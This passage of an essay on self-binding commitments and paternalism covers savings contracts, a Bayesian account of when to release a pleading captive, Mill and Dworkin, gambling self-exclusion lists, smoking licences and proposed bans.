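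Emergencies surely caused some of these defaults, but probably not most of them. Defaults caused by emergencies would be expected to spread fairly evenly over the months, yet about 31% of clients stopped right after the opening deposit, while people in the sample reported emergencies at a rate of only about 3% a week. John thinks many clients misjudged themselves. Four in five had chosen the smallest penalty allowed, which may have been too small to make them save. People whose answers showed preference reversals, but who reported feeling little temptation, were especially likely to sign up and then default.

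Clients with less say over their household's money also defaulted more often. They may have learned only after signing how hard it is to get 150 pesos a week out of a family budget, which is the sort of thing only a later self can know. When the bank invited clients to sign up again, 71% of the defaulters declined, as did 35% of those who had completed their plans.

The second trial weakens the claim that the earlier self knows best, because that claim depends on him understanding his later self. It doesn't show that the later self was right to stop saving. If the penalties were too weak, they could be made stronger. But in John's model, a penalty large enough to keep a very impatient person saving also applies if they lose their income and can't pay in, and for some people that risk outweighs the benefit of saving. However, 51 clients finished their plans, with savings of 950 to 7,150 pesos,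 and they could have paid all the defaulters' penalties for about 223 pesos each.

### What the bystander can learn from a plea

Unlike a bank, which can judge a contract by its average result, a bystander must decide about one person. Suppose, for illustration, that he thinks the man in the chair is equally likely to be sane or mad, so the odds of sanity are 1 to 1. To update these odds by Bayes' rule, he multiplies them by the probability of hearing what he hears if the man is sane, divided by the probability of hearing it if the man is mad.

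A sane man and a madman would both beg to be let out. If both are certain to beg, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. The bystander is therefore right not to take the begging as a sign of sanity, but he would be wrong to take it as a sign of madness, which is easy to do when someone is screaming at him.

Suppose the prisoner mentions a detail of his former life that one of the visitors can confirm. Say a sane man would mention one with probability 0.8 and a madman with probability 0.05. The ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, so the odds that he is sane rise from even to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

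The bystander also has to compare the two mistakes. If keeping a sane man tied up costs 1 unit and releasing a madman costs 10, the expected costs are:

| Odds that he is sane | Cost of releasing him | Cost of keeping him bound | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5.00 | 0.50 | Keep him bound |
| 16 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.94 | Release him |

Given these harms, the bystander should release him once the odds of sanity pass 10 to 1. Different guesses can change the answer. If a madman had a 0.1 chance of producing the detail, perhaps because he had overheard his guests talking, the odds would reach only 8 to 1, and the bystander should leave him in the chair. If the bystander instead began by thinking madness four times as likely as sanity, the odds would reach only 4 to 1, which is also too low for release.

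The estimates of harm are guesses too. A ten-to-one ratio might suit a restraint that lasts an hour and does no lasting harm. But if Rilian stays in the chair, he goes back under the spell and forgets he was ever free of it. If that is as bad as anything a madman would do, the visitors should release him as soon as they think he is more likely sane than mad.

This arithmetic doesn't help with Schelling's patient, who at night wants to die and at noon wants to live, because it assumes that one of the selves is mad, and perhaps neither is. It is more useful to a friend who is holding a drinker's car keys and hears that the baby is ill, because he can check by phone.

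## When others may restrain someone who has not asked

Most paternalism restrains people who have not asked for it. A friend might keep a drinker's car keys because the drinker asked him to, but legislators pass motorcycle helmet laws without such a request from motorcyclists. The best-known argument against these laws comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that we may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good.

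Mill makes an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, you may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, so you may only warn him unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a commentary on Mill, adds that if he turns out to want to cross anyway, stopping him once was not wrong, but stopping him again would be.

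The man on the bridge has not asked to be restrained, so anyone who grabs him is guessing what he wants. The guess is very likely right, and he can correct it a minute later.

Mill gives less support to Ulysses's decision to bind himself in advance. In *Principles of Political Economy* he says that people usually judge their own interests best, but not when they try to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future. He trusts a judgment based on present experience more than an irrevocable one made beforehand. He also wouldn't enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery. On this view the later self has the better claim, at least when the earlier self has left him no way out.

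### Consent that people would have given

In *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, Dworkin tries to use the Ulysses case to justify laws that nobody asked for. He agrees that the crew may ignore Ulysses' pleas, and points out that the rest of us also know we are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or foolish. He argues that it would be rational for us to take out "social insurance policies" by letting a legislature restrain us in certain kinds of case. He admits that this is close to a blank cheque, so he looks for restrictions that any fully rational person would accept.

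He thinks such people would want some protection against choices that are far-reaching, dangerous and hard to reverse, such as taking an addictive drug, and against choices made in passing fear or depression. For suicide, he thinks they would accept a compulsory waiting period but not an absolute ban. The authorities would have to prove the danger to a high standard, because it is "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". The authorities would also have to use a less restrictive method if one existed, even at great expense.

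Dworkin tests the idea on seat belts. He admits that he doesn't fasten his own, although he has weighed the risks much as everyone else has and thinks he should. This is akrasia, and a law would only make him do what he already thinks best. He then imagines a driver who knows the statistics but says that the nuisance of fastening a belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin suspects that this driver's values are inconsistent, and that after a serious crash he would admit the nuisance wasn't so bad.

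The Victorian Web objects that people talk this way about drivers but not about mountaineers, mainly because they admire mountaineering. Dworkin answers that a seat belt hardly interferes with driving, while a ban on climbing could take away something central to a person's life. The difference is real, but someone other than the driver still decides how much the nuisance matters. Dworkin himself warns that an argument about what is rational may really be about values.

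The driver's case also shows why hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent. Ulysses tells the crew what he wants and gives them permission to act on it. A theory about rational people gives, at best, a good guess at what the driver wants. The driver can't add exceptions to his hypothetical consent, as Yvain did with his oath, or withhold it, as someone can by declining to sign a self-binding directive. If he says that he would never have agreed, Dworkin has to reply that a more rational version of the driver would have. This may be a good argument for the law, but it no longer rests on the driver's consent. Hypothetical consent is more useful in the case of the man on the bridge, because there is no time to ask him.

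### Lists that gamblers join

Governments can avoid guessing by restraining only people who volunteer. Missouri has done this for casino gamblers since 1996, according to *Self Exclusion Programs*, a page on the state's problem-gambling website. *Light Bondage*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says that people joined the list by filling out a form in person in front of an official, who checked that they seemed sober and of sound mind. Casinos must then stop marketing to them and refuse them credit.

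Anyone who gambles while on the list risks arrest and the loss of any winnings. The first person to join Michigan's similar list was also the first arrested for breaking the ban. Prospect reports that he got a year's probation and that the state kept the $1,223 he had won. Another Michigan man joined a list run by a casino, but when he changed his mind, the owners let him back in within half an hour, which is a good reason not to let casinos run these lists.

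Missouri's ban originally lasted for life. *New rule lets people take themselves off casino exclusion list* (Lippmann, 2012) reports that in March 2012 the state began letting people apply to leave the list after five years. About 11,000 of the 16,500 people on it had already been there that long. A spokeswoman said many people had told the state's gaming commission that more gamblers might sign up for a shorter ban, because a lifetime ban is intimidating.

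Under the present rules, set out in the Missouri Gaming Commission's *About the List of Disassociated Persons*, a person can leave the casino list only once, and anyone who rejoins stays on it for life. The state's newer list for sports betting lapses after five years unless the person renews it. Five years is long enough to show that someone's wish to leave isn't just a passing impulse.

*Theorising Gambling Self-Exclusion Agreements*, a 2023 law article by Long, reviews the evidence on how well self-exclusion lists work. Nearly all the studies find that some people keep gambling during their exclusion by going to another jurisdiction, switching to another form of gambling, or getting into venues that should turn them away. Researchers still generally think the lists help somewhat. But only people who want to stop have much reason to join, so some of them would probably have cut down anyway.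 Capitol News Illinois reports that Illinois plans to close one gap by installing identity card readers wherever it allows video gambling.

Gamblers also exclude themselves for odd reasons. In one study of online gamblers that Long cites, 26.3% of self-excluders signed up because a gambling company had annoyed them. In New Zealand, a venue manager can exclude a suspected problem gambler who declines to sign up, so signing up there is weaker evidence of what the gambler wants.

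Long thinks these lists are much harder to justify than they look. If the gambler at the door can't make a competent decision, staff should turn him away whether or not he signed anything. If he can, they need a reason to follow his old decision instead of his new one. The philosopher John Davis, who wasn't writing about gambling, suggests that when a person's preferences conflict, we should follow any further preference they have expressed about how to settle the conflict. Long considers treating the self-exclusion form as a preference of this kind, but objects that the gambler can say he has changed his mind about that too.

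This is a strong objection, but it doesn't address cases where nobody can tell whether the gambler is competent. Casino staff can't find out, so it is reasonable for a gambler to tell them in advance how to treat him when they are in doubt.

### Licences for smokers

Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004), in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, propose a scheme meant to avoid taking sides between a person's selves. They divide a smoker's life into three periods. Suppose she always values things one period away at 0.54 of their present worth, and things two periods away at 0.486. When young, she thinks a unit of health in old age is worth 0.486/0.54 = 0.9 units of pleasure in middle age. In middle age, she thinks it is worth only 0.54 units, so she smokes more than her younger self wanted.

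An ordinary cigarette tax would please the young smoker at the expense of her older self. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla would instead let the young smoker buy a licence. In middle age she would pay an extra tax on each pack, but would also get a fixed refund equal to the tax she expected to pay, and later a small final payment. Smokers who didn't want a licence could keep buying cigarettes at the usual price.

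Suppose a pack costs $6 and a smoker would smoke 120 packs a year without a licence. The licence adds $2 a pack and refunds $200, and she cuts down to 100 packs. The refund covers the $200 in extra tax she pays on those packs, but each pack she gave up would have cost her $8.

Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla conclude that her middle-aged self loses nothing, but this is only approximately true, and only for small taxes. In the example, she ends up buying 100 packs for $600. She could have done that without the licence, but she preferred to buy 120. The final payment has to be large enough to make up the difference.

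She could also leave the scheme by giving up a small fee, so it is much gentler than a Ulysses contract. But the scheme would be hard to run. Shops would have to check everyone's identity card, and a friend without a licence could still buy cigarettes for her. The government would fine people who paid less tax than they had agreed to, which would punish a woman who had quit smoking unless officials could tell that she wasn't cheating. And smokers who don't foresee their own weakness would never buy a licence. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla accept that restraining those smokers would be paternalistic.

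### Does the state favour the wrong self?

Reason has few complaints about schemes that leave people free to stay out, but it objects that governments will always assume that the long-term self is the one to help. The economist Glen Whitman questions that assumption with the example of an old man in poor health who regrets his wild youth. The man may regret it because he now cares too little about the past, since his pains are close and his pleasures are long gone, and not, as we suppose, because he cared too little about the future when he was young. Misers and workaholics also show that people can plan too much. *Light Bondage* concludes that there is no neutral position from which to say whose preferences should count.

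The argument from Ainslie's theory for favoring the earlier self still holds fairly well here. On day 0 of the earlier example, the person was about equally far from both rewards, so neither looked unduly large. The old man is close to the costs and far from the pleasures, so by the same reasoning he is a poor judge.

Prospect takes a better reply from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who holds that we act freely when we act on a desire that we want to have. A heroin addict who wants the drug, but wishes he didn't, is not free in this sense when he injects it. This reply doesn't depend on time. Nor does it require the state to favour prudence, because the state can ask people which of their desires they endorse, and a miser who is proud of his thrift need not sign anything.

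The answers may not be stable, though. Long quotes Elster's example of a man who wants cream cake, wishes he didn't because he is vain about his figure, and wishes he were less vain. The man then wonders whether he wishes to be less vain only when he wants cake. So Frankfurt's idea supports voluntary lists better than it supports a ban, because a ban applies regardless of what people endorse.

*Paternalism can be kind, just not to present-you*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, defends restraint even for people who don't want it. A policy may harm you now but do your future self more good, and you may not care about that self as much as he will. This makes smoking a little like harming someone else. But somebody must still weigh the smoker's pleasure at thirty against his health at seventy, and Whitman's old man shows that even the smoker may be bad at weighing them.

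### Bans, and whose standards to use

Reason's *Save Me From Myself!* describes smokers in Washington who supported a ban on smoking in bars because they hoped to smoke less. The ban would also restrain smokers who had not asked for restraint.

*Against Autonomy* (Conly, 2013) goes much further. Conly would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, and require people to save more. She begins with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and says that if he won't believe a warning, someone should grab his arm. She thinks many everyday choices are like this, because errors in thinking keep people from reaching their own goals.

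She argues that education and high prices hadn't solved the problem, since about 20% of American adults still smoked. She also doesn't see why a ban is worse than a tax so high that people can't afford to smoke. She finds no clear line between informed and uninformed choices, or between voluntary and involuntary ones. So she would weigh each law's benefits against its drawbacks, including the psychological burden of being restrained.

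The man with the antifreeze is much like the man on Mill's bridge, because he is wrong about a plain fact and will be glad you stopped him. Most smokers, by contrast, know that cigarettes are dangerous. Conly answers that people can know a fact without fully taking it in, and that most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke. She may be right about most of them, but some have taken in the danger and would still rather smoke, and a ban treats them the same as everyone else. This is a problem for Conly, who wants to interfere only in ways that reflect people's actual values.

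In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) distinguishes judging people by their own standards from judging them by someone else's. A doctor uses someone else's standards if he gives a Jehovah's Witness blood against the patient's wishes because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken. Ben-Moshe contrasts this with the case of Mr. R., a rider paralysed from the neck down by a fall. Two years before the accident, he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. A few days after it, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He is fully able to make the decision, but an intern wants to refuse because Mr. R. isn't thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by.

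Ben-Moshe thinks the intern's kind of paternalism is easier to justify, especially if Mr. R. could come to agree with it on reflection. If he still wants to die after talking it through over an extended period, the doctors should accept that this may be what he really values. Ben-Moshe also warns that doctors may mistake their own values for the patient's, and leaves open whether the benefits are worth the risk. Rilian's visitors would run a similar risk, because nearly everything they know about his past comes from the years when he was enchanted.

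### What supporters of Ulysses contracts have to accept

Mr. R. told his wife what he valued, but he didn't ask her to overrule him if he changed his mind. Someone can therefore accept Ulysses contracts and still think the intern is wrong. They have to give up the idea that a person's current wishes always take priority, and they can hardly object in principle to self-exclusion lists or smoking licences. They can also accept Mill's bridge example, in which the person restrained hasn't asked to be.

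People who would keep Ulysses tied up may also have to accept restraining others who never asked, depending on their reason. If they would do it because he ordered it, they don't have to accept Dworkin's insurance policies or Conly's bans, since the driver and the smoker gave no such order. If they would do it because his earlier self sees more clearly, his order is only evidence of what is good for him. They would then have to consider restraining people who never asked whenever other evidence was just as good, and it would be hard to avoid weighing costs and benefits in every case, as Conly does.

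A rule of always keeping to the earlier decision also has a problem. Long imagines a casino whose terms include a promise never to self-exclude. If a gambler signs, the rule would hold him to that promise even if he later wanted to stop. Schelling might answer that the casino extracted the promise for its own profit. But suppose the gambler asked for the clause himself, because he wants to live recklessly and is afraid of becoming sensible. Anyone who would enforce a self-exclusion form but not this clause is relying on more than consent. Long concludes that they must think it better for the gambler not to gamble, but perhaps they need only believe that people should always be free to stop doing something that may ruin them.
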